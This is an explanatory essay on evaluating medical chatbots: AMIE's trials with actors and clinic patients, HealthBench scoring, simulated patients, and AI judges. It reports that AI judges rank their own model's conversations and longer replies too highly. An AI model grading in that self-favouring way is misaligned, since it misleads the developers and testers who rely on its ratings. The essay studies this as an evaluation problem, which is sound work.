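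Experienced doctors do leave things out. McClure, Gall and colleagues (1985), in *Assessing Clinical Judgment*, sent standardised patients with uncomplicated rheumatic disease to 26 family physicians. In these brief visits, only 4% of the doctors explored how the illness affected the patient's life, and none asked about depression. When the complaint was confined to one part of the body, fewer than half asked about disease elsewhere. A doctor who names the right joint disease can still miss depression that also needs treatment.

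The studies that found little benefit from thoroughness are poorly suited to answering this objection. Nendaz and colleagues chose common conditions that a doctor could diagnose mainly from the history and examination. In such cases, an expert's shortcuts work best and a long list of questions is least likely to uncover a rare emergency. Gordon's study also had too few cases to settle the matter.

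Scoring questions only by how many bits of uncertainty they remove would make the problem worse, because it ignores the harm an answer could prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a patient has a dangerous disease. A question that settled whether the patient had it would be worth only 0.08 bits, less than a question about the weak symptom. But if a chatbot asked it of 1,000 such patients, it would find the disease in about ten of them.

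That is a good reason to ask almost everyone with a given complaint certain questions, but not to make interviews longer in general. The long interview about the woman's headache collected 12 facts but did nothing to protect her from blindness. Someone who has already settled on tension headache can keep asking about stress and sleep without correcting the mistake. Elstein and Schwarz list excessive data collection as a result of anchoring, because people who don't revise their opinions enough need more evidence to become certain.

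Some evidence suggests that considering more diseases protects better against diagnostic error than collecting more facts. Nendaz and colleagues found that doctors and students who considered more possible diagnoses were somewhat more likely to be right, after allowing for experience. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* tested ISABEL, a program that suggests diagnoses a clinician may have missed. With its suggestions, doctors and students left out fewer important diagnoses, even in easy cases. Neither study tested whether considering more diagnoses prevented harm to patients, and the ISABEL study was not a randomised trial.

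A scorer could list the dangerous conditions that might explain each chief complaint and give a chatbot credit for getting answers that help rule them out. For a man with chest pain, finding out whether exertion makes him breathless would then earn more credit than learning everything about his job, sleep and diet.

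## Can doctors or AI judges rate the whole conversation?

Someone who reads an entire consultation can judge things that a diagnosis or a list of facts leaves out, such as whether the chatbot explained itself clearly, noticed that the patient was frightened or said when to come back. Doctors can do this, but it takes them a lot of time and they often disagree. AI judges can mark thousands of conversations, but they tend to favour long replies and replies written by their own model.

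### A medical exam for a chatbot

Tu and colleagues modelled AMIE's trial on the OSCE, the practical exam that medical schools run with standardised patients. Actors in Canada and India played each of 159 patients twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors. The order was random, and the actors did not know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a doctor. After each chat, AMIE or the doctor filled in a form with a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan for the patient.

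The actor then rated the consultation on 26 points. Three specialists in the relevant field rated the conversation and the form on 32 points, and the study used the median of their ratings. Most points had a five-level scale from very unfavourable to very favourable, and some were yes-or-no questions. Tu and colleagues adapted the questions from a British patient questionnaire, a practical exam for British physicians and a review of good communication with patients.

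AMIE did significantly better than the doctors on 30 of the specialists' 32 points and 25 of the actors' 26. An earlier version of the study, which Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, based on 149 cases, had reported 28 of 32 and 24 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the specialists counted only the first condition on the list or all ten. (The doctors listed 5.4 conditions on average, so the longer counts gave AMIE more chances.)

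The specialists found no clear difference between AMIE and the doctors on two points, both of which matter for safety: whether the consultation ended with an appropriate recommendation to seek more urgent or specialised care, and whether AMIE or the doctor had made anything up.

The specialists also seem to have given AMIE more credit for its questions than the diagnoses support. Both exceptions concern diagnosis and management, so the specialists must have preferred AMIE's history taking too. But when Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' conversations as well as its own, it was about equally accurate with both. AMIE's questions had apparently brought out no more useful information than the doctors' had. Its questions may still have been clearer or kinder, which this comparison doesn't measure.

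Another explanation is the length of AMIE's replies. AMIE and the doctors took a similar number of turns, and patients wrote a similar number of words to each, but AMIE's replies were much longer and more structured. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made AMIE seem to spend more time on each patient, and patients are known to be happier with doctors who spend more time with them.

Text chat probably also put the doctors at a disadvantage. They had only two practice sessions in a format they rarely use with patients, and they couldn't use their voices or faces to show sympathy. Nearly all of the patients the actors played had a disease to find, while much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling diseases out. The trial therefore shows that AMIE could beat doctors at typed consultations with actors, but a further study was needed to test it with clinic patients.

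Tu and colleagues also cut the conversations off at different points and had AMIE diagnose from the turns before the cut. Accuracy levelled off within about ten turns, whether AMIE or a doctor had asked the questions. Later turns could still affect the ratings, for instance through a good explanation or a careless goodbye.

Having three specialists review each of 318 consultations requires 954 readings, and a developer who changed the chatbot the next week would need another 954.

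### Marking one reply to a fixed conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has doctors write down their criteria once so that their judgment can be reused. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*). Each conversation has its own rubric, or list of criteria, and an AI judge decides whether a reply meets each one.

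A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something the reply should avoid. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official formula:

score = points for all the criteria the reply met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose the 61-year-old man with chest pain has just said that antacids help. The two replies here and the criteria below are invented. The first reply tells him that he has reflux and nothing is wrong with his heart, but that he should get help if the pain spreads to his arm. The second says that reflux is likely and asks whether he gets breathless when he exerts himself.

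| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about symptoms on exertion | +8 | No | Yes |
| Says which changes need urgent help | +7 | Yes | No |
| Names reflux as a likely cause | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Rules out heart disease without enough evidence | −6 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |

A single reply can score below zero, and that negative score counts toward the average over all conversations. The final result is that average, or zero if the average is negative.

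This is much fairer than per-turn similarity, because two replies with no words in common can both get full marks. But the second reply ends with a question that nobody answers. If the man does get breathless, one chatbot might send him to hospital and another might recommend more antacids, yet both would keep their 65%.

In HealthBench, the model under test writes only the last reply in a conversation that someone else has written, though Liu and Liu call these conversations multi-turn. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the AI judge's instructions to "score the last turn", and *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, uses them in translation. HealthBench is therefore a frozen-transcript test and can't show whether a chatbot would conduct a good interview.

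The conversations average 108 words, and a quarter have 18 words or fewer, so many are too short to contain an interview. Most are also synthetic, so they may lack real patients' slang and changes of subject.

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It moves further away from history taking, because the person typing is a clinician who wants help with a patient's care, with paperwork or with medical research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*. The news site The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from the launch:

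| | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI chose the conversations partly because its own models performed poorly on them, so the scores should be lower than in everyday use. This selection also makes comparisons with other companies' models harder to interpret. All of these models now have newer versions.

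*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system that combines several AI agents, reports that the clinician sends only one message in 78% of the 525 conversations. The rest still affect the score, which fell by 5 to 6 points when the developers gave their system only the clinician's last message, which might be just a request for a table. The choice of judge made a larger difference. One AI judge gave the complete system 66.0% and GPT-5 gave it 58.5%. That 7.5-point gap is larger than the 4.4 points between GPT-5.4 and the doctors.

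OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on the original test, HealthBench. It also has one on mental health tests with simulated users, which are closer to a live conversation.

### AI judges for live consultations

AI judges have rated simulated consultations since at least 2023. In tests of DISC-MedLLM, a Chinese medical chatbot, one language model played the patient and GPT-4 rated the resulting conversation for qualities such as proactivity and helpfulness.

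*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,097 conversations between 366 simulated patients and nine models from 2024 and 2025. The chatbot knew only the patient's name and reason for coming. The patient program tracked 27 emotions, from anxiety to relief, and updated them after every chatbot message, so a patient who felt rushed could hold something back. Half of the conversations had 13 messages or fewer, and less than 1% reached the limit of 50.

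The rubric has 105 dimensions, including question management, medication safety and conciseness, though some apply only to certain kinds of visit. Fajardo and colleagues gave each dimension a four-level scale with no middle level, so that the judge had to decide whether the chatbot was competent. For each group of dimensions, the AI judge first wrote an imaginary discussion among a committee of experts with different views. A second model then read the conversation and the discussion and assigned the scores.

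GPT-5 averaged 60–70% in areas such as core medical competence and patient safety. These percentages were converted from a scale of 1 to 4 to a scale of 0 to 100, so a mark of 3 becomes 67%, which can look like a weak pass. GPT-5's average was therefore close to 3, which Fajardo and colleagues describe elsewhere as competent. They also conclude that GPT-5 falls well short of what safe use would require, but they don't say what mark would be enough.

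Scoring each dimension separately shows weaknesses that one overall rating could hide. The OpenAI models scored highest in every broad area except communication, yet they and Grok 4 scored 20% or less on question management, pacing and conciseness. All nine models did badly on differential diagnosis. But only 24 of the 366 patients had come for a diagnosis, all of them with anxiety or depression, so that result may be a poor guide to how well the models would diagnose someone with chest pain.

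Nobody knows how closely these marks match doctors' opinions, a limitation Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge. The judges all came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and one of the nine chatbots was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The imaginary committee doesn't help much with this problem, because one model writes all its members' views.

Small details in the judge's instructions can also skew its ratings. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) asks an AI judge to rate the quality of the assistant's messages across the whole conversation. If the conversation is too short to assess, the judge must give a score of 4 out of 5. A chatbot that ends the conversation after one exchange would then get a good score for a skill it has hardly used.

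### How often doctors agree

OpenAI tested HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with physicians'. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring only if the physicians agreed often.

The AI judge and the doctors didn't agree especially often. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.71 for GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement would give 1, and a coin toss at most about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got the same result.

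The physicians' 60,896 grades also cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations. In the 3,474 cases that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the physicians' grades don't show how well GPT-4.1 grades responses on those.

Doctors can agree fairly well when they rate a single reply but hardly at all on where a conversation started to go wrong. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis, clinicians marked the last reply in each conversation against specific criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. They also labelled every turn to try to show where a chatbot's replies began to get worse. Their kappa on those labels was 0.03, hardly better than chance, and the researchers withdrew that part of the study.

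This result weakens the case for replacing per-turn similarity with a doctor's opinion of each turn. It comes from one set of labels in one field, and clearer instructions might have improved agreement. But adding more turns or conversations can't fix labels on which experts agree no more than they would by chance.

### Judges that prefer their own conversations

An AI judge may rate its own model too generously. Counting how often a judge ranks its own model first is a poor way to measure this bias, because that model may actually be the best.

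Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing different judges' opinions of the same text. In this Stanford-led study from September 2026, eight models each interviewed the same 200 simulated patients. A ninth model, from the French company Mistral, played every patient. The same eight models then acted as judges, and each ranked all eight conversations with a patient from best to worst without seeing which model had produced them. For any conversation,

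bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model's judge

If the model that produced a conversation ranks it third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is 1. The quality of the conversation doesn't affect the result, because every judge has read the same conversation.

The researchers did the same with single answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. The last column below shows how often each judge ranked its own model's conversation above a rival's.

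| Judge | Bias, single answers | Bias, eight-turn conversations | Own conversation ranked above a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 1.20 | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 0.90 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.80 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.41 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 0.11 | 28% |
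| All judges | 1.22 | 0.61 | 58% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own conversations above other models', but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias was moderate. Qwen3.5-122B usually ranked its own conversations below other models', but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

Bias was about half as large in conversations as in single answers, but the number of turns probably isn't the reason. Ansari and colleagues also had the judges rank shortened versions of the conversations. The bias was already low after two turns, at 0.57 positions, when the chatbot had spoken only once. It was 0.53 after four turns, 0.62 after six and 0.61 after eight, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The conversation and single-answer tasks differ in other ways, such as who is asking and what a good reply contains.

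A difference of half a position can decide which of two similar chatbots comes out ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures imply that it ranked its own eight-turn conversations between second and third on average, while the other judges ranked them closer to fourth.

At least some of the eight AI judges overrated their own model's conversations. If all eight had ranked the conversations correctly, their preference for their own over a rival's would have averaged 50%, but it averaged 58%. Any single judge might still be right about its own model and the other seven wrong. Ansari and colleagues can't rule this out because their comparison with physicians isn't finished.

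### Longer replies, higher marks

AI judges seem to favor longer replies more strongly in conversations than in single answers. Ansari and colleagues compared replies to the same patient rated by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them. A chatbot that wrote twice as much ranked 2.7 places higher out of eight in eight-turn conversations, compared with 1.3 places higher for single answers.

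Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer reply can contain an extra warning or a better explanation. But in an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, some AI judges gave high scores to long answers paired with unrelated questions.

People may also favor longer replies, which complicates the AMIE result. None of these studies measured how much AMIE's longer replies contributed to its ratings. Researchers could test this by having the specialists rate versions of AMIE's replies cut to the doctors' usual length.

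A rubric can penalize a chatbot for the length of its replies. *PatientAgentBench* gives its lowest mark to a chatbot that buries important information in too many words, or whose replies are so short that they seem dismissive. *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses consultations from the Chinese service JD Health, includes a length limit for each case in its criteria. A program can check such a limit without judging style, but someone still has to decide how long a reply to a frightened patient should be.

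### What the remedies leave unsolved

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several companies. With four judges from four companies, only one would share a model with any given chatbot, so averaging their rankings would shrink a bias of 0.61 positions to about 0.15. A tester could also ignore each judge's ranking of its own model. But a chatbot from a fifth company would have no judge biased in its favour, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, as they may share one about answer length. Using a different model from the same company as the judge is unlikely to be enough, since judges favoured their company's two models by about as much as they favoured their own answers.

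Hiding the models' names does very little to reduce the judges' bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the single questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The judges are presumably responding to a familiar style, which hiding the names doesn't remove.

Narrow yes-or-no criteria depend less on the judge's taste than a mark out of five for "clinical utility" does. But Pombal and colleagues (2026, cited by Ansari and colleagues) found that judges favoured their own models even when the criteria were fully objective. HealthBench also shows its judge how many points each criterion carries, which reveals whether a "yes" will raise or lower the reply's score.

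A yes-or-no criterion can be too strict if it combines several requirements. For example, if a criterion requires the reply to ask about breathlessness, sweating and arm pain, a chatbot that asks about two of them gets the same zero as one that asks about none. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) investigates this by splitting such criteria and marking the replies again. The problem could matter a great deal in HealthBench Professional, where a single "no" can remove most of a reply's score because there are only 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, or about two each.

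Splitting everything into small items has the same problem as checklists, on which experienced doctors sometimes score below students. It may also favour long replies, because a chatbot that mentions more things will meet more criteria unless some criteria penalize rambling.

Physicians can rate a sample of the conversations to check the AI judge, which is the only remedy that could show whether its ratings are medically sound. They have to repeat the check when the judge, the language or the kind of patient changes. The check also can't make the judge more reliable than the doctors themselves. If two doctors often disagree about whether a warning was clear enough, a judge whose ratings always match one doctor's will often differ from the other's.

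### Who sets the standard?

Diagnostic accuracy depends on human judgment, as these ratings do. In the AMIE trial, the same specialists provided both, and Tu and colleagues reported separate accuracy results for an exact match and for a closely related condition. Per-turn similarity and coverage also depend on people's choices.

The main difference is that people choose the rules for an automatic score in advance, while a rater judges each conversation separately. Automatic scores are more consistent, which helps when comparing two versions of a chatbot. But BLEU would also consistently give a high score to the useless question about eating.

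In *DistressBench*, the score depends on which replies count. Its rule is to count only the last one. When the researchers gave credit for anything the chatbot had done at any point in the conversation, 13.5% more of the criteria counted as met, and agreement between the automatic marks and the clinicians fell from 91% to 83%. That drop doesn't show that the original rule is better, because the clinicians had been told to mark only the last reply and so would have disagreed with any other rule. Whether a chatbot deserves credit for a warning it gave three messages earlier depends on whether the patient is likely to remember it, and neither agreement figure measures that.

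## Do scores from simulated patients hold for real patients?

A chatbot can only work with what the patient tells it, so every score from a live test depends on the patient as well as the chatbot. Researchers have found ways to keep simulated patients close to their case records. But when an Oxford-led team gave simulated users and members of the public the same tasks, the simulated users' results poorly predicted how people did.

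### How a program fails as a patient

Simulated patients often volunteer facts that the chatbot hasn't asked for. Suppose a chatbot asks the 61-year-old man with chest pain whether eating brings it on. He replies that spicy food does, that antacids help and that he never gets breathless. The chatbot gets three facts from one question, including two it might never have asked for. Its coverage and probably its accuracy go up, although its questions are no better.

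A simulated patient can also invent facts. Liu and colleagues point out that if an answer contradicts the record, the diagnosis a real doctor made from that record may no longer apply. If the man with reflux says that the pain spreads to his arm, a chatbot could reasonably diagnose a heart problem, but it would be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues also warn that a language model asked to play a patient may refuse, or may reveal during the conversation that it is an AI.

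Even a truthful simulated patient may speak more clearly than real patients do. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions. They describe patients who mention critical details only gradually, or who ask questions that assume a false belief about a diagnosis. The patients' messages averaged 142 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the 15 words that Liao and colleagues (2023) allowed their simulated patient. The comparison is imperfect because forum posts are written rather than spoken, but a rule that stops a simulated patient from revealing too much can make its answers unrealistically short.

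Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 of these patients' questions and follow-ups. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 averaged 75 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59 on the second follow-ups. Real patients wrote the messages, but they wrote their follow-ups after reading a doctor's reply, so some may not have fit the model's previous answer.

### Keeping the patient to the record

*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) splits the simulated patient's job into three parts. A state tracker sorts each of the chatbot's messages into one of ten categories, which determines how the patient should respond. A memory bank supplies the relevant part of the record, and a response generator puts it into words. The table applies five of the categories to the man with chest pain.

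| Chatbot's message | Category | Patient's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything relieve the pain? | Effective inquiry | Mentions the antacid |
| Have you been abroad recently? | Ineffective inquiry (not in the record) | Says no |
| Is anything else wrong? | Ambiguous inquiry | Asks for a more specific question |
| You should have an electrocardiogram. | Effective advice | Reports the normal result |
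| Lie down and raise your legs. | Demand | Says that this is only a consultation |

The program looks up only what the question calls for, so it is less likely to reveal other details. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that a chatbot wastes a turn if it asks a broad question. Doctors often ask such questions on purpose to hear what the patient brings up first.

To check the simulator, Liao and colleagues built 4,000 test questions from 50 hospital cases. They measured, among other things, whether the simulated patient answered good questions completely, added facts the chatbot hadn't asked for, or leaked facts in reply to a poor question. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in the test conversations, and human reviewers corrected the answers. The check therefore measures how well the simulator follows its rules, but gives little evidence of whether real patients behave that way.

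Every simulator also needs a rule for questions that the record doesn't cover. This one answers "no", which can invent a fact about the patient. In a sample conversation, a patient with a lump on the ear denies any family history of ear disease, although the record has no information about it. Answering "I don't know" is safer, but it is unrealistic for questions that real patients can answer, such as whether they smoke.

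In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six people without medical training played 66 scripted patients. They answered "unknown" to questions the script didn't cover. If "unknown" seemed implausible, they consulted a researcher, who could approve a brief answer that fitted the illness. This is a sensible compromise, but it would be hard to keep up over thousands of automated conversations.

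Such rules can also conflict within a single test. *MedRoundsQA* counts "no" as the simulated patient's correct reply to a question about a symptom missing from the record, but under its published instructions, the patient should say "I am not sure about that".

MMD-Eval, Liu and colleagues' test, fills templates from its 2,636 patient records so that the simulated patient doesn't invent facts. Two small models interpret the chatbot's questions. Liu and colleagues trained them on conversations between two copies of GPT-4, because chatbots send fewer and longer messages than doctors do. These models sometimes misread questions. On validation data, about one in seven of the topics they detected in a question wasn't there, and they missed a similar share of those that were. A chatbot that asks about breathlessness might therefore get an answer about diet and miss the fact it asked for. The templates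 also sound stiff. Liu and colleagues tried having a language model rewrite the replies in everyday speech, but this may bring back some of the risk of invented facts.

A simpler control is to limit how many facts the simulated patient gives per answer, as MAQuE does. This stops one lucky question from revealing the whole record, but a talkative real patient would exceed the limit immediately and a guarded one might never reach it.

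### The same chatbot with a different patient

In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the model that played the patient. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when another copy of GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model from 2023. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 patients gave more detailed answers. Each figure has a sampling error of about three points, so the trend is only suggestive. But the six-point difference between the highest and lowest scores is at least as large as the gaps in many published comparisons between chatbots.

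Interview length mattered far more. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the interview from 20 exchanges to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Limiting how many facts the patient gives per answer could have a similar effect, because the chatbot then needs more exchanges to gather the same information.

In *MedRoundsQA*, the choice of patient model affected accuracy less than in *AgentClinic*. With GPT-4o as the doctor, accuracy on 100 cases was 29% when Claude played the patient, 30% with DeepSeek-Chat and 31% with GPT-4o. The newer patient models may be more alike than those in *AgentClinic*, and strict instructions to follow the record may also reduce the differences between them.

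How the patient talked made a larger difference. In another experiment, *MedRoundsQA* kept each case record fixed and varied the patient's education across six levels, from unable to read to medically trained. Every chatbot was more accurate with more educated patients. The gap between the lowest and highest levels was about 7 to 8 points, which is large for chatbots whose accuracy after an interview was at most 42%. Patients who spoke broken English also got worse diagnoses than native speakers, as did manual workers compared with professionals. The patient's mood had a modest effect.

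In one case, the patient has heart failure. In the low-literacy version, the patient talks about eating too much salt, and the chatbot suggests stomach and bowel problems. In the more educated version, the patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, so the chatbot asks about breathlessness when lying down and reaches the right diagnosis.

The example patients in *MedRoundsQA* differ in the facts they give, although the paper describes the personas as differing only in how they express the same facts. The patient who can't read has had "this pain for a while" and can't say when it started. The one with medical training rates the pain 7 out of 10, says that it spreads to the right shoulder, reports nausea, vomiting and fever, mentions gallstones in the family and suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The instructions also allow this patient up to eight sentences per answer, and someone with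 only elementary schooling up to three. Educated patients may well tell doctors more, but the 7 to 8 points then reflect how many facts the patient supplied as well as how clearly the patient spoke.

Difficult patients may be especially hard to simulate. Schmidgall and colleagues instructed some simulated patients to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sex, race or other characteristics, and GPT-4's average accuracy fell only from 52% to 51.3%. GPT-4 may cope well with distrust, or the patients may not have been very distrustful. GPT-4 openly refused to follow such instructions in 25 of 215 conversations about gender bias.

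### Chatbots used by the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written in the second person, including a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a common cold. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

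The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and a response counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

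The researchers also gave each model the full scenario without a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
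| Participant chooses the right level of care | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, but it must still have done so in fewer than half of its responses.

Part of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the chatbots enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant held information back to test the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one received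 advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

At least as much of the loss came later, after the chatbot had mentioned a correct condition. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so people could hardly pick out the good suggestions. *MedRoundsQA* cites this study as consistent with its finding that chatbots do worse after an interview than with the full record. But *MedRoundsQA* scores the chatbot's diagnosis, so it can't detect when a patient hears the right answer and ignores it.

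Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot. They gave it some of the usual instructions: to have no medical knowledge, use everyday language and add no symptoms. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human figures.

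A tester could not easily correct for that optimism, because simulated users' scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a straight line relating people's scores to simulated users' scores across the ten scenarios. For level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so if simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people typically scored only 2 or 3 points higher. For naming a condition, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores had no predictive value.

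The simulated users were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Running the same model ten times seems to reproduce little of the variation among ten different patients.

The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The participants weren't ill, and the models were general chatbots that nobody had instructed to take a history. A 2026 model, or a chatbot that asked for the missing symptoms, might have done much better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well people would do with today's chatbots, but much stronger evidence that a simulated patient can follow its instructions and still mislead the tester.

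### AMIE's first clinic patients

After the trials with actors, AMIE's developers tested it on patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients who completed a text chat with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. The analysis covers the 98 patients who also had their appointment.

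A supervising physician watched every chat by screen sharing. Supervisors were to stop a chat if the patient asked, or if they saw a danger to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by AMIE, or possible clinical harm, but they never had to. They spoke to patients on three occasions, once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a news report from October, gives a higher count, with supervisors correcting or adding to as many as six chats.

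The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed, so the study can't show what would have happened to patients who used AMIE on their own.

To judge AMIE's suggested diagnoses, three internists read each patient's medical record eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then compared AMIE's list with the final diagnosis, counting very close matches as correct. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and anywhere on the list in 90%.

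These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the clinic doctor's judgment. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on them. In the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors had an advantage, because they could learn from the appointment itself and often from AMIE's transcript as well.

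The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of the surveys they returned, and in 57% they thought that AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did. But nobody can tell from this study whether those changes led to better diagnoses, fewer tests or quicker recovery. Brodeur and colleagues fairly describe it as a test of feasibility.

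The clinic also ran into problems that case files rarely contain. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking, one pregnancy and the other mental health, and could not continue because the study excluded both topics. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list. Even so, the study's patients were probably easier than average, because they had to speak English as their main language and own a computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients.

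### What only a trial can measure

Some of the most important results of a consultation come after the chat ends, so they don't appear in the transcript. The eight-week review allowed time for an illness to become apparent and for test results to come back. A trial that randomly assigned patients to a chatbot or to usual care could also measure how soon they got the right treatment, how many emergencies were missed and how many people had unnecessary tests. It would also capture any harm that occurred because patients misunderstood or ignored good advice.

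Serious harm is rare, so such a trial has to be large. Suppose that usual care misses an emergency in 1% of patients and a chatbot would halve that to 0.5%. The approximate number of patients needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result is about 4,700 patients per group, or 9,300 in all. The Boston study took eight months to reach 100, and at that pace a trial of this size would take about 60 years. Even if every one of the clinic's urgent visits counted, it would take more than four.

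Studying each of those patients would also be expensive. In Boston, one physician watched each chat, three more rated it and three reviewed the patient's record. Recruitment was so slow that the researchers raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50.

The technology changes while studies are being run and published. The Boston researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses were slow, so their results combine two systems. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal publication in October 2026, 18 months after the study began. By then, CLIMB had tested the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2024, and their paper appeared 16 months later.

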